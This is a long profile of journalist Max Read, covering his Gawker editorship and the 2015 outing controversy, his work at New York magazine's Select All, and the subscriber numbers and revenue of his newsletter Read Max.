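# Max Read: his career from Gawker to the newsletter Read Max

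## Gawker, 2010 to 2015

Max Read is an American journalist and screenwriter who writes about internet culture, the technology industry and politics. He worked from 2010 to 2015 at Gawker, a New York blog on media, celebrity and politics, and ran it for about his last sixteen months there. He then edited Select All, New York magazine's section on technology and internet culture, and has published the email newsletter Read Max since October 2021. Read describes his subject in his biographical note as "the weird ways the internet makes us think, feel and organize ourselves".

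### A gossip blog that lived on advertising

Nick Denton, a British former journalist, launched Gawker from his New York apartment in December 2002. Its first editor was Elizabeth Spiers, who had been an equity analyst. Spiers wrote in Talking Points Memo that Gawker caught on because it covered the New York media, and media people like to read about themselves. Denton added sister blogs, among them Gizmodo (technology), Deadspin (sports), Jezebel (women's interest) and Kotaku (video games), and called the company Gawker Media. By 2014 it had eight publications and some 300 employees, according to "Did I Kill Gawker?", an essay Read wrote for New York magazine in August 2016. e-flux's *Who killed Gawker?* reprints the essay's opening.

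Denton started the company with no outside funding, and in 2016 he and his family still owned about 65 percent of it, according to Mathew Ingram, then a senior writer at Fortune. Gawker Media's sites were free to read and sold advertising, so each page view earned a little money and a widely shared post earned a lot. Ingram put the company's audience at more than 100 million visitors a month. By 2016 the company was on course for over $50 million in yearly revenue, as much as a third of it from links to Amazon and other retailers. Denton used traffic figures to guide his decisions, and a profile in Vice called his use of analytics his greatest innovation, rather than the gossip.

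Gawker's editors decided what to publish by asking whether a story was true and whether it was interesting, according to company guidelines cited in Reason's *Bullies and Hypocrites*. Denton liked to say that the version of a story journalists told each other over drinks was always better than the one in the paper. This approach produced scoops. Fortune (2015) credited the company's sites with exposing a crack-smoking mayor of Toronto and a football star's fictitious dead girlfriend. In Time's *What It Was Like to Work for Gawker Media in Its Heyday* (2016), a former Deadspin writer recalled that nothing advanced a career at the company like a big scoop that upset powerful people. Neither of the editors' questions concerned the person the story was about, and that omission ended Read's time at Gawker in the summer of 2015.

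### Read's editorship

In 2009 Read was an intern at the Daily Beast, a news site, and a fan of Gawker's "gleeful disdain" for the kindness he thought propped up the lame and the fraudulent. The next year he got a chance to audition for a blogging job at Gawker, and hesitated only because of its reputation for instability and pressure. He was deputy editor by early 2014, when the editor-in-chief, John Cook, left to run the investigative site The Intercept (TheWrap, *Gawker Editor John Cook Joins First Look Media*). Poynter (2014) reported in March that Read would succeed Cook.

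Within weeks, Read had sent the staff a memo listing things he no longer wanted to see, which Rosenberg printed in full in *Gawker Rips Buzzfeed in Ban on 'WTF,' 'Epic' and Other Internet Slang*. He banned "derp", "OMG", "amazeballs" and other slang because he wanted Gawker's writers to sound like "regular adult human beings, not Buzzfeed writers or Reddit commenters". He also banned the word "massive" and supplied some thirty synonyms, including "Brobdingnagian". The memo is funny, but parts of it are ordinary good editing. For example, Gawker's writers relied on struck-through text for jokes and corrections, but Read banned it because the line disappears when Google or Twitter copies a headline, which can reverse the meaning. Writers who made a mistake were to change the wording and link to a comment recording the original.

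His memo on new hires that July, which Beaujon (2014) published in full, has the same tone. Read told the staff that Leah Finnegan was coming from The New York Times because she "has a good Instagram account and hates the right people", and that she would help each of them "fake intelligence and sophistication day to day". He was joking, but "hates the right people" is a fair description of what the company paid for. Read also joked that Aleksander Chan, who had broken the story of a radio host's racist tweets, was getting a full-time job partly so that he would have health insurance if one of the host's fans tried to murder him.

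Read had money to spend, and in his first week as editor-in-chief he was told to expand the staff from 13 to 25. In August 2014 Denton flew the editors and the technical department to Budapest for a lavish meeting about Kinja, the company's publishing and commenting software, which Denton hoped to turn into a public platform on the scale of Facebook. In January 2015 Read stopped running every post on the front page, newest first, and moved most stories to sections on media, news, politics and other subjects. Chris Thilk (2015), who quoted the announcement on his site, thought it meant Gawker was giving up the last traces of being a blog.

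GamerGate also began in August 2014. The former boyfriend of the game developer Zoë Quinn published extensive personal information about Quinn, including, according to Ingram, an allegation of an affair with a writer for Kotaku. People using the hashtag #GamerGate turned the allegation into a charge of corruption in games journalism, which Wikipedia describes as false, and harassed Quinn and other women in the industry with rape and death threats. They had no official leaders and mostly used pseudonyms.

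Gawker Media owned Kotaku, which made it an obvious target for GamerGate supporters. Sam Biddle, who wrote for Valleywag, Gawker's section on Silicon Valley, made it a bigger one with a sarcastic tweet in favour of bullying. GamerGate supporters then pressed Gawker's advertisers to withdraw. Later, according to Digiday's *GamerGate's new approach*, they went after the firms whose software delivers the advertisements. A Reddit user posted a lengthy tutorial on Gawker's supposed suppliers and urged others to lobby them. Gawker's business was unusually vulnerable to this method because advertisers have no stake in a blog's journalism and can leave at the first sign of trouble.

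### The story of 16 July 2015

At 8:26 on a Thursday evening, Gawker published a post by Jordan Sargent, a staff writer, about a married publishing executive who had arranged by text message to pay a male escort $2,500 for a night. The meeting never took place. Gawker named the executive but not the escort, who was its source and, by the site's own account, had tried to extort the executive. According to a timeline in the Columbia Journalism Review, Tommy Craggs, executive editor of the whole company, had worked on the post, and Heather Dietrick, its president and chief lawyer, had cleared it. Sargent went on to a party at Denton's, where some colleagues congratulated him while others watched the angry tweets arrive.

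Read defended the story on Twitter, writing that, given the chance, Gawker "will always report on married c-suite executives of major ..." who cheat on their wives. Poynter (2015) pointed out that this defence worked only if Gawker knew the couple had no understanding that allowed affairs, and called the post an invasion of privacy with no redeeming social value. The journalist Glenn Greenwald, whose reply appears in Mediaite's *Greenwald Tears Apart Gawker*, told Gawker to drop the moralizing pretexts. The New Republic opposed outing people except for public figures who back homophobic policies, and the executive was not one.

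By Friday the advertisers Discover and BFGoodrich were suspending campaigns or pulling out. Craggs told the other managing partners that he would have to resign if they voted to remove the post. The six partners, who ran the company, voted 4 to 2 to remove it. Denton, Andrew Gorenstein (advertising), Scott Kidder (operations) and Erin Pettigrew (strategy) voted for removal, and Craggs and Dietrick voted against. The votes were counted while Craggs was on a plane to California. At 2:30 that afternoon Denton announced that he had taken the post down, the first time Gawker had removed a significant news story for any reason except factual error or a legal settlement.

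The editorial staff, who had just unionised, condemned the removal that evening, though they said they did not all agree about the post. On Saturday Read told his writers that he would leave if Craggs did, and that he would spend the weekend begging Craggs to stay. Both resigned on Monday 20 July. In his letter, which TheWrap's *Gawker Executive Editor and Editor-in-Chief Both Resign After Gay Porn Story Fiasco* reproduces, Read hardly discussed the merits of the story. He objected that "non-editorial business executives were given a vote", which he called an unprecedented breach of the firewall between advertising sales and editorial.

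Denton answered within half an hour. He called insisting that the post stay up "an extreme interpretation of editorial freedom" and an abuse of a privilege, and said he had stepped in "to save Gawker from itself". In statements that the public radio station WFDD carried, he stood by the story as true and lawful to publish, but said he was ashamed to have his name on an account of a closeted man's private life. He now said that the decision was his alone and that the majority had merely supported it. On Tuesday the partners told the staff that there had been no vote.

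This matters because a founder overruling his editors is different from an advertising chief doing so. The partners' text messages, which Craggs copied into his farewell memo, contain evidence for both possibilities. Kidder wrote that he had backed Denton's call and would never have proposed removing a post himself. But Denton had warned the partners on Sunday that the staff would ask "why you voted as you did". Read and Craggs seem to have been right about the procedure. They also had a reason to fear the precedent. Craggs wrote that the only earlier hint of interference came when Gorenstein wondered aloud in a partners' meeting why the company had not fired Biddle.

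The story was still indefensible, and some of Gawker's own writers said so. Rich Juzwiak, who had once decided against outing a football player, called it "inhumane", though he said he would rather work somewhere bold enough to make such mistakes than somewhere too frightened to risk them. Reason accused Gawker of inconsistency, since its writers had condemned other people for publishing celebrities' stolen nude photographs but now claimed the freedom to expose a relatively obscure man. Denton responded by adding a third test to the existing requirements that a story be true and interesting. The interest, he wrote in a memo reported by Poynter (2015), "should be worth the hurt inflicted".

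He offered buyouts to anyone who disliked the new line, and Poynter (2015) listed Read and Craggs among those who took one. By November, Read was editing a temporary blog on internet culture for New York magazine, according to Adweek's *RD Recap*.

A year later, in "Did I Kill Gawker?", he no longer defended the post. He wrote that he and his colleagues "hadn't exposed any great hypocrisy" but had thrown the full weight of their moral convictions behind "a bit of gossip", confirming what the world already thought of Gawker, that it was "needlessly cruel". This comes close to conceding the critics' case and goes further than anything in his resignation letter. In *Max Read on Gawker, "Sculder" Fanfiction, and Slack Rules*, an episode of Slate's podcast ICYMI, he later talked about stories he regrets publishing.

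### The Hogan verdict and the closure

The post that bankrupted the company dated from 4 October 2012, when, as Popula (2018) recounts, Gawker published a clip from a blurry security-camera video of the retired wrestler Hulk Hogan having sex with a radio host's wife. Read was on the staff but did not run the site. The editor, A.J. Daulerio, posted the tape himself, according to Vanity Fair. Cook replaced Daulerio the following January, as Adweek's *A.J. Daulerio Steps Aside as Editor of Gawker, John Cook Takes Over* reported. Brooklyn Magazine's *People in Your Neighborhood* later introduced Read as a man some people associated with the Hogan post, which gives him a larger part in it than the dates support.

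Hogan sued for invasion of privacy. Denton argued that Hogan had made his sex life a public subject himself, so the tape was evidence about a celebrity's boasting. Hogan tried twice to pursue the claim in federal court and failed, but the case went on in a Florida state court, where a jury awarded him $115 million in March 2016. The total judgment came to $140 million.

The public learned only after the verdict that Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, had paid for the suit. Thiel had resented Gawker since 2007, when it published a post saying that he was gay. He said he had begun coming out to people he knew and meant to continue on his own terms. He told The New York Times that Gawker was "a singularly terrible bully". CJR set that remark beside the opposite worry from Ingram, who told the magazine that Gawker was one of the few outlets really critical of Silicon Valley.

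On 10 June 2016 the Florida judge gave Hogan immediate access to Gawker Media's assets. Gawker's lawyer asked for a week's delay to appeal, then a day, then two hours. The judge refused each time, and the company filed for bankruptcy the same day. In August the broadcaster Univision bought Gawker Media at auction for $135 million and kept six of its sites running. Read wrote that Univision thought the Gawker name too toxic to keep. The blog published its last post on 22 August 2016, thirteen months after he resigned.

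### "Did I Kill Gawker?"

Read's essay came out three days before Gawker closed. In it, he treats the closure as a murder with several suspects. The First Amendment Coalition lists them as Denton, Read himself, GamerGate, Daulerio, Thiel and the internet.

Read argues that Denton overreached. In 2014 Denton imagined at least a decade of work on Kinja, after which "we'll be the ones doing the acquiring"; within two years he had abandoned it. The software also had problems. Poynter (2016) recalls that Jezebel's staff had to publish an open letter to their employer about violent images that users kept posting in the comments. In his final post, which Newser summarised, Denton called Gawker's fate "predestined", and he later told New York magazine that he had hated the site. The Daily Beast quotes him as saying that talking to the writers of 2012 to 2015, a period that includes Read's editorship,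 was "like talking to a bunch of robots".

Know Your Meme's *Gawker Media* reports that Read ranked GamerGate's supporters among the most effective enemies Gawker ever made. Their boycott more plausibly made the company afraid of losing advertisers than ruined it financially, since revenue was still on course to pass $50 million in 2016. GamerGate showed the business staff how fast strangers could frighten advertisers, and when advertisers began to leave again in July 2015, the partners removed the story at issue in less than a day. Read also told Brooklyn Magazine that to anyone who had been through GamerGate, "the entire Trump campaign made sense", down to the way its supporters talked.

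The sharpest disagreement came from Tom Scocca, the company's executive features editor, who had worked closely with Read. In *Gawker Was Murdered by Gaslight* (2016), he wrote that Gawker closed because one rich man secretly spent millions to destroy it: "That is the only reason." Scocca thought Read's account of the July 2015 post was honest and probably as good as anyone could write, but he objected to the place Read gave the post in the chain of causes. Scocca argued that Thiel's hidden money brought lawsuits at a rate the company had never known, and the legal bills exceeded its insurance. Not knowing why, the business side concluded that the editors were reckless, and the editors concluded that the business side was cowardly. By this account, Read was blaming himself for a symptom of Thiel's campaign, the quarrel that drove him out.

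Scocca's argument is strong on the bankruptcy. Every publication makes mistakes, and Gawker, even in its wildest years, had never come close to paying a million dollars for one. But "the only reason" goes too far. Thiel could pay to bring the case before a jury, but he needed a post that a jury would punish, and Daulerio had written one. Even Denton came to doubt that post, saying in an interview that Ingram reported that the point behind it was worth making, but "I don't know if that form was the right one." The judgment alone also doesn't explain why Univision kept six sites and dropped Gawker. Gawker's reputation mattered in that decision, and the July 2015 post had done much to establish it.

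Denton gave Fortune (2016) a concrete reason to blame the internet, Read's last suspect, though blaming it sounds like an evasion. He said The Village Voice, New York's old alternative weekly, would have offended a Tampa jury just as much forty years earlier. But nobody on that jury would have read it, he said, whereas Hogan's neighbours in Florida could all read Gawker.

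## New York magazine and the attempt at screenwriting, 2015 to 2021

Read's first job after Gawker was editing Following, a blog on internet culture for New York magazine. He edited it from 2 November to 19 December 2015, and the writer Kyle Chayka joined him, as Adweek reported. New York described the blog as a "pop-up", a format it was already using a year earlier, according to *New York magazine creates 'pop-up blogs'* (O'Donovan, 2014).

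In late April 2016, New York turned the experiment into a permanent section called Select All, with Read as editor. MediaPost's *The Daily Blog* (2016) reported the launch on April 28. The section started with five editorial staff, who were to publish about ten posts a day and several videos aimed at Facebook users, according to MediaPost's *New York Launches Select All Tech Vertical* (2016). In his opening post, Read promised to keep covering "the weird and wonderful ways people express themselves" online. He also promised gadget recommendations and coverage of social media stars' careers and the effect of Silicon Valley's biggest companies on everyone else.

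Advertising funded Select All, as it had Gawker, and Adobe was the launch partner. AdExchanger reported that New York's publisher had built separate sites for a national audience, including The Cut (fashion) and Vulture (culture), rather than expand as a local business. Select All was its technology site. In *A year of Read Max*, Read recalls that when he managed sites like this, he wrote and rewrote memos on what his site was for, so that the advertising staff could improve their pitch to "American Standard Urinals or whatever".

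He gave a less commercial account of the section's purpose to Brooklyn Magazine, in an interview that seems to date from early 2017. He wanted a general site "smart enough for insiders who care a lot about this stuff" that outsiders could also follow. Some of those readers would want advice on what to buy, and others to understand the companies whose platforms they used. He had expected the section to be fun. Gawker once had a subsite called Weird Internet for strange things its writers found online, and Select All ran similar items, such as one about a piece of wood that appeared to contain the soul of a dog. But by the time of the interview it was also covering the memes of Donald Trump's supporters, work the interviewer considered vital to democracy.

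### From GamerGate to Trump

Read explained this change by saying that "the way online is now is the way everything is five years later." His example was GamerGate. He recognised its behaviour in Trump's supporters and in Trump himself, who got past the usual social controls by attracting attention and doing little else.

He had already written about the election in *Maybe the Internet Isn't a Fantastic Tool for Democracy After All*, which New York published in November 2016. The essay opens with a story that the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling told in Wired in 1995. In the story, an unnamed Japanese man brought a case of modems to Prague in 1989 and gave them to engineering students, who used them to spread manifestos and news of riots. Within months the Communist government fell. Read doubts that the modems had much to do with it, but he thinks Silicon Valley came to believe the story's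 moral, that connecting people leads to democracy. He cites China's paid commenters and Russia's trolls as counterexamples, since they use the same networks to mislead the public and drown out opponents. In a passage excerpted on the Benton Institute's page *Max Read*, he concludes that technology companies have broken up the old arena of public debate and have "neither the interest nor the ability" to rebuild it.

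When Brooklyn Magazine asked Read about that essay, he narrowed its claim. He replied that saying the internet is bad for democracy is like saying talking is bad for democracy, and that talking does harm only when people have to do it in "very specific and bad ways". He thought Facebook made people talk in such ways, through ideas built into it about how they should think and deal with one another. He wanted to reduce the power of companies like Google and Facebook until the internet was competitive and decentralised again. He called face-to-face conversation the core of any working democracy, but he did not want people simply to log off.

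People who had watched GamerGate had already seen a leaderless crowd treat harassment as a game and use outrage to get coverage, so they had less reason than most political reporters to find 2016 bewildering. This also explains why a section on memes ended up covering a presidential campaign.

It is much weaker as a general law. It rests on one case, which Read picked after he knew the result, and even that case doesn't fit the timetable, since Trump announced his candidacy less than a year after GamerGate began. A resemblance in style is also weak evidence of what won the election. Persily (2017) opens an essay on the digital campaign with the history people might have written if Hillary Clinton had won, in which she won by perfecting Barack Obama's online targeting methods. With a small shift in votes, the same internet would have seemed to favour well-funded professionals.

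GamerGate is poor evidence for the charge against Facebook, because its supporters gathered around a Twitter hashtag and organised on Reddit, where the rules and layout are quite unlike Facebook's. Breaking up the largest platforms might be worthwhile for other reasons, but Read's own essay gives grounds to doubt that it would fix this. Small networks would be as vulnerable as large ones to the problem he describes there, that people will always be able to flood networks with junk because networks cannot distinguish legitimate traffic from illegitimate.

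### Memes, Facebook and the fake internet

Read has called his five years at New York "a fantastic education on how a magazine is made". At Gawker he and his colleagues mostly wrote posts of 200 or 300 words, and for a long time editors read few of them closely. At New York a print feature might take one to three months and involve meetings with the editor and the art department, he told the screenwriter John August in *Scriptnotes, Episode 656* (2024). By 2017 he was also writing a column, Life in Pixels, which The Common Good's speaker biography, *Max Read*, describes as being about "the internet and other signs of the apocalypse".

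"The Year in Memes", published at the end of 2016, was an interactive calendar with one meme for each of the year's 366 days and more than 30,000 words of text. According to FIPP's *The story behind New York Magazine's highly praised 'Year in Memes'*, Read and two associate editors, Madison Malone Kircher and Brian Feldman, assembled it in about two months. They counted something as a meme only if people had remixed it, which ruled out videos that people only watched. Their daily posts for Select All filled half the calendar, but to fill the last few days they had to search other countries and platforms they seldom used. New York's editorial director, Ben Williams, justified the feature by saying that memes had never before had so large an effect on the wider culture. It was a finalist for a 2017 National Magazine Award in the multimedia category.

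In October 2017 New York published *Does Even Mark Zuckerberg Know What Facebook Is?*, a long feature on the company's effect on the world. Read compared Facebook to a four-dimensional object that people see only in slices, an image that Willison (2017) shared in a blog post that month. This position is more cautious than the one in the Brooklyn Magazine interview, because if nobody can see Facebook whole, it is hard to be sure how its design affects the way people argue.

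Select All lasted a little over two years. New York then merged it with Daily Intelligencer, its politics and business site, to form a news and opinion site called Intelligencer, according to MediaPost's *New York Magazine Combines Sections To Produce 'Intelligencer' Site*. This was almost certainly in 2018, because the new site launched with "2038", a podcast about life twenty years ahead, which Read presented with his fellow editor David Wallace-Wells.

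Read's best-known piece from this period, *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?*, appeared in the print issue of 24 December 2018, after the merger. It begins with a fraud case in which, according to US prosecutors, eight people took $36 million from advertisers by faking both the websites and the audience. They set up empty sites that passed for those of publishers such as Vogue and sold space on them for real video advertisements through automated exchanges. They then used malware on 1.7 million computers to send fake visitors that clicked, moved the mouse and appeared to be logged in to social networks.

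Read took his main idea from a New York Times report about YouTube. For a time in 2013, half of YouTube's traffic came from bots posing as people. Employees feared that the software for catching fraud would start to treat the bots as real and the humans as fake, a point they called "the Inversion". Read wrote that the internet had passed the Inversion in 2018, though not "in some strict numerical sense". He meant that people online could no longer rely on their sense of what was real. He made the same point on NPR that week, in an interview that Spokane Public Radio carried as *How Much Of The Internet Is Fake?* (2018), where he talked about people's natural ability to tell real from fake.

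His evidence about measurement is strong. Facebook had admitted to misreporting several figures, and advertisers were suing it for overstating how long people watched its videos. Facebook put the overstatement at 60 to 80 percent, while the plaintiffs put it at 150 to 900 percent. Publishers, including Select All, had also made plans around Facebook video. On YouTube, 5,000 views could cost as little as $15.

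The claim about perception is less well supported, since Read relies on anecdotes and his own unease. Gillespie (2018), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot*, accepted the traffic figures but asked whether they were really a problem. The question is fair because bot counts include the programs search engines use to index pages, which don't deceive anyone. A former Gawker colleague was more impressed, and in Hmm Daily's *No One Is Prepared to Come to Grips With Unreality* (2018) he called Read's piece a "conceptual scoop", meaning that it made readers notice something they already knew.

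The piece is best when it explains causes. Read argued that the internet had lost trust rather than truth. He said years of chasing traffic on unregulated platforms had made it more sensible to be fake than honest, so he did not think searching for an earlier, authentic internet would help. He called instead for cultural and political reform, in Silicon Valley and elsewhere, but did not specify the reforms.

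He revised his view of the platforms in "Going Postal", published in Bookforum on 3 September 2020 (Bookforum, *Max Read*). Reviewing Richard Seymour's book on social media, *The Twittering Machine*, Read asks why people keep posting when it plainly hurts them. His examples include a student who tweeted a long list of her privileged classmates and then revealed that her own mother ran ExxonMobil's chemicals business. Critics such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, blame software that exploits weaknesses in the brain. Read accepts that the platforms work like casinos, but points out that "Mark Zuckerberg is not pointing a gun at anyone's head". He thinks the critics repeat Silicon Valley's old utopian mistake of treating the effects of networks as inevitable, except that they now expect networks to turn everyone into a zombie rather than a democrat.

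Following Seymour, he suggests that users get something out of the damage, perhaps oblivion, or what Freud called the death drive. He admits that this sounds like "Freudian mumbo jumbo" but says that, as a frequent user, he finds it about right. The idea is even harder to test than the theory it is meant to improve on. Still, it corrects a real fault in his comments to Brooklyn Magazine, where he described what Facebook did to people but hardly considered their own part in it. The essay was chosen for the 2021 edition of *The Best American Essays*, as he mentions in *Why you should read Read Max*.

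### Hollywood, and a lost Twitter account

In 2018 Read began writing a television series with Cord Jefferson, another former Gawker writer, about their time at the company. He told August that he had written no fiction since high school and had forgotten how much he loved it. Selling the series made him a member of the Writers Guild of America, East. The union had organised Gawker's staff while he worked there, but it was certified just after he left.

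He quit *New York* magazine in 2020 to write for the screen. In *Four years of Read Max on Substack*, he describes giving up "a great job" for "a dream in Hollywood that very quickly crashed and burned", at about the time his child was born. He then needed work that would pay, interest him and leave time for his family, but he could not see how to build such a career.

Read doesn't say there what caused the crash, but the fate of the Gawker series is an obvious candidate. Apple had picked it up for its streaming service as *Scraper* and hired two more former Gawker editors as writers. In December 2020 The New York Times reported that Apple had dropped the series after its chief executive, Tim Cook, learned of it, according to 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook intervened to kill Apple TV+ original series about Gawker* (2020). Apple had old grievances against Gawker and its sister site Gizmodo. Gizmodo had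 published pictures of the iPhone 4 before its release in 2010, and Gawker had outed Cook as gay in 2008, as iMore's *Tim Cook reportedly killed off an Apple TV+ show* notes. The series went back on the market. Read kept a manager and kept writing scripts, but in 2024 he told August that he had not worked in a writers' room since starting his newsletter. Television work was so scarce by then that he thought it wiser to focus on reliable income.

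He had given up Twitter and Instagram in May 2020, several weeks into New York City's lockdown, "abruptly, silently, and much later than would have been healthy", he wrote in "Going Postal". He told August that he would lie in bed looking at his phone and getting furious at people he didn't know. He also said that he owed much of his career to Twitter, where he had about 50,000 followers when he quit. Editors treated a following like that as a kind of résumé, and he meant to reactivate the account whenever he had something to promote. Twitter erased closed accounts after thirty days, and at some point Read let the thirty days run out and lost his.

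## How the newsletter Read Max works and what it earns

Read launched Read Max on 18 October 2021 on Substack, a platform where writers publish email newsletters and sell subscriptions. Substack keeps 10 percent of what readers pay, and the payment company Stripe takes about 3 percent more. Read's television plans had failed, and he thought of the newsletter as "a one-year experiment" to tide him over while he looked for freelance journalism and screenwriting work. Then Hollywood's writers went on strike, and fewer publications paid well for freelance articles. By October 2024, in *How to Substack*, Read was calling the newsletter "effectively and actually my full-time job".

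Read started the newsletter without a Twitter account. This seemed a serious handicap, because the newsletter business looked to him from outside like an offshoot of Twitter, and several writers told him that the quickest way to gain subscribers was to pick a fight there. He compared subscribing to a writer who does this to paying for a tank battalion to attack whichever educated professionals the subscriber finds most annoying. After a year, he concluded that a newsletter could probably survive without Twitter but would grow more slowly. He also thought his writing had improved, because ideas he would once have given away in a few tweets had become 1,600-word columns.

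### Free essays and paid recommendations

Each week Read sends one essay to everyone on his list and one email of recommended books, films and articles to paying subscribers, as he explains in *Welcome to Read Max*. On Substack, a paid subscription cost $5 a month or $50 a year, according to the notes to the 2025 Read Max podcast episode *The Silicon Valley canon and malformed publics*. Paying subscribers also got his running lists of good films and books, and a discount on merchandise such as caps.

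He borrowed this format from Blackbird Spyplane, a newsletter about culture and shopping. The essay can be a column, an interview or an explainer, but it has to make sense on its own because its commercial purpose is to reach new readers. Readers share it, and some of the people who see it join the free list. The recommendations email then persuades some of them to pay, by showing everyone a teaser and reserving the rest for paying subscribers. Read admits that "in the most cynical sense" the essay is marketing. He suspects that people pay more readily for something specific than for the vaguer idea of supporting a writer.

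An early failure supports his view. In his first year, Read planned a series of long, funny explainers for paying subscribers only, and wrote one on web3, a proposed version of the internet built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies. It attracted few new paying subscribers, and few existing ones read it. Read thought the timing might have been bad, but ordinary posts brought the same growth for less work, so he dropped the idea.

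Read describes his job as being a "textual YouTuber for Gen Xers and Elder Millennials who hate watching videos". In his view, a successful Substack writer sells an attitude, a set of enthusiasms and the chance to watch somebody think a subject through, whereas a reporter produces separate articles that are judged individually. The closest job in journalism is writing a weekly opinion column. A strong voice and a willingness to be the main character matter more than technical skill, and he notes that many of the best writers are uncomfortable with both. This may be why appearing on other people's podcasts worked so well for him, since it gave him an hour to advertise his personality to listeners who were already used to paying for subscriptions.

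Read's advice to beginners is mostly about stamina. He says they should publish every week, ideally more than once, and that before starting they should ask themselves whether they could write 1,200 fairly lively words in mid-July, when nothing is happening, without feeling ashamed of them. Early on, he says, consistency matters much more than quality. They should allow a year to see whether the newsletter might work, and at least 18 months for it to pay.

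Two years earlier he had sounded less happy about this, calling constant posting "the iron law of internet publishing" and one of its many bad incentives, since it wins a bigger audience while making the newsletter worse. His compromise is two posts a week. He was sure that four would bring faster growth, but the work would make him miserable, and he would rather do it for an employer who provided health insurance.

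The advice also comes from someone with unusual advantages. Read had lost his Twitter followers, but he still had a decade of work at Gawker and New York magazine, and friends in the business with newsletters and podcasts. He had 926 paying readers after a year, and a beginner on the same schedule would be unlikely to match that.

### Subscribers and revenue

Read published a report on the business every October from 2022 to 2025. His later statement that he gained about 13,000 free and 850 paying subscribers a year gives a rough estimate for 2023. His figures run as follows, with estimates from them marked "est.":

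| October | All subscribers | Paying | Conversion rate | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,185 | 926 | 7.0% | about $50,000 after fees |
| 2023 | 26,000 to 29,000 (est.) | 1,750 (est.) | 6.0 to 6.8% (est.) | $96,000 before fees (est.) |
| 2024 | about 42,000 | about 2,600 | 6.2% | about $141,000 before fees |
| 2025 | 60,500 (est.) | about 3,400 | 5.6% | $186,000 before fees (est.) |

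The conversion rate is the share of all subscribers who pay, so for 2022 it is 926 divided by 13,185. The revenue figures are projections of what current subscribers will pay over the coming year. While the list is growing, the money received so far is lower than the projection. In October 2024, for example, Read had taken in about $125,000 over the previous twelve months. The 2025 estimate is the 2024 projection plus the increase of roughly $45,000 that Read reported. After fees of about 13 percent, it comes to around $162,000, more than three times the 2022 figure.

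The conversion rate fell as the list grew. Between October 2022 and October 2024, Read Max gained about 5.8 paying subscribers for every 100 new subscribers, but only 4.4 in the following year. Part of the drop may be a delay, since people often read for free before they pay. A newsletter's first readers are also likely to be the most enthusiastic, while people who arrive later through an automated recommendation may hardly know who Read is. These are net figures, so cancellations also lower the rate.

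The number of paying subscribers more than tripled even as the share of subscribers who paid fell. But Read considered 5.6 percent "very low for a twice-weekly paywalled newsletter". Substack suggests that 5 to 10 percent is normal, and most of the writers he had asked thought 7 or 8 percent was more realistic. He blamed his format, writing that Read Max is really two newsletters and that someone who enjoys free criticism of the technology industry may have no interest in a paid email about old thrillers.

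### What Substack's cut paid for

In return for its 10 percent, Substack recommends newsletters to people who subscribe to others, so Read could gain subscribers without the self-promotion he finds distasteful. His list grew by 18,500 in the year to October 2025, but his ten most successful posts from that year brought in only about 2,800 subscribers. Read said Substack's recommendations drove "quite a bit" of his growth.

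Substack's cut was worth paying if Read's paid subscriptions grew by more than about 10 percent a year. On the estimate of $186,000 a year, the cut was about $18,600. Each of his 3,400 paying subscribers brought in about $55 a year, so he needed about 340 new ones to cover it. Gaining 800 would add some $44,000, well over twice the cut, while gaining 300 would add only $16,500, slightly less than the cut. Read used the same rule of thumb when he wrote that the fee had been worth paying because he grew by much more than 10 percent a year.

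These estimates credit Substack with every new paying subscriber, though some would have found Read anyway. If Substack brought in only half of them, their payments still covered its fee at 800 new subscribers a year, but covered less than half of it at 300. However, the estimates count only the first year of payments, and a subscriber who stays for three years pays three times. Any other service would also have charged Read something. At 300 a year, then, leaving Substack was reasonable to consider but not an obvious decision.

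### The slowdown of 2025

Read Max's growth nearly stopped in 2025. The newsletter gained about 600 paying subscribers between October 2024 and February 2025, twice its usual pace, but only about 200 in the next eight months. Read had always told people to judge a newsletter by the year rather than the month. By that measure Read Max was doing fine, with 809 new paying subscribers compared with 850 the year before, but he had never been through such a long flat period.

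He suggested several causes. Donald Trump's return to office had probably brought a rush of subscribers to people who wrote about Elon Musk's part in the new administration. Readers might be tired of newsletters or news, or cutting back because they expected a recession. Summer is also always slow. But because the change was so abrupt, he thought the most likely explanation was that Substack had altered its recommendation algorithm in late February.

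The evidence for that is mixed. In the comments on Read Max, another newsletter writer described the same rise and fall, except that this writer's free list had kept growing quickly while the number of paying subscribers shrank. The conversion rate had dropped from about 15 percent to 8 percent in about five months. If Substack had simply stopped sending writers new readers, growth in the free list should have slowed first. Tired or worried readers better explain that case, and several commenters said they already subscribed to more newsletters than they could read.

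Read's subscriber numbers later gave his theory more support. In March 2026 the Read Max home page, *Explaining the weird new future and recommending weird old books*, listed the total as "over 62,000". That was at most about 2,500 more than in October, after a year in which he had added 18,500, so few new readers of any kind were arriving. The rush of early 2025 may also have drawn in people who would otherwise have subscribed that summer.

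Read kept the essays free because they were how people found him, and he expected that charging for some of them would hurt growth. Instead, he decided to ask for money a little more directly and to give paying readers more. He announced a regular live conversation with John Ganz, a podcast that would not be about the news, and a second recommendations newsletter.

Read did hold the conversations with Ganz, who wrote *When the Clock Broke* and runs the newsletter Unpopular Front. They already had an "intermittent podcast", as Read called it in *Steelmanning Peter Thiel*. In April 2025 they also tried a live video, but Read wrote in *Escape from Slopworld* that he accidentally ended the stream once and Ganz's connection failed twice. The regular series was due to start on 22 October 2025, and that autumn Ganz (2025) was offering a recording to his own paying subscribers. The two discussed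 politics and technology every other Wednesday. Anyone could watch live, but only paying subscribers got the recordings. The series was still running in April 2026, when Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff joined them to discuss "Muskism".

Substack could bring a writer a large audience when it chose to. In December 2025 it notified users across the platform about the conversation, and 7,000 people turned up. Many had no idea who the hosts were, according to Ganz in *Talking to Max Read and Jay Caspian Kang*. Substack had apparently told them, wrongly, that the subject would be Venezuela.

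The other two plans seem to have come to nothing on Substack. Read had hoped to start the new podcast in December 2025, but by late April 2026 his podcast feed had only 29 episodes, going back to July 2023, and listed him and Ganz as the hosts. In April and early May 2026, paying subscribers still got one set of recommendations a week. Read had also tried sponsors before the slowdown, but they brought in very little. In October 2024 he put his income at about $2,000 from advertisements and about $400 from links to shops.

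On 13 May 2026 Read announced that Read Max was moving to Patreon, where fans pay writers, podcasters and other artists for membership, and offered his readers a free month. His Substack archive ends there, so he published no fifth October report on the platform. Other writers were leaving too. Slashdot's *Writers Are Fleeing the Substack Tax*, a summary of a Verge article, lists complaints including the 10 percent fee and the way Substack promotes its own brand and social features.

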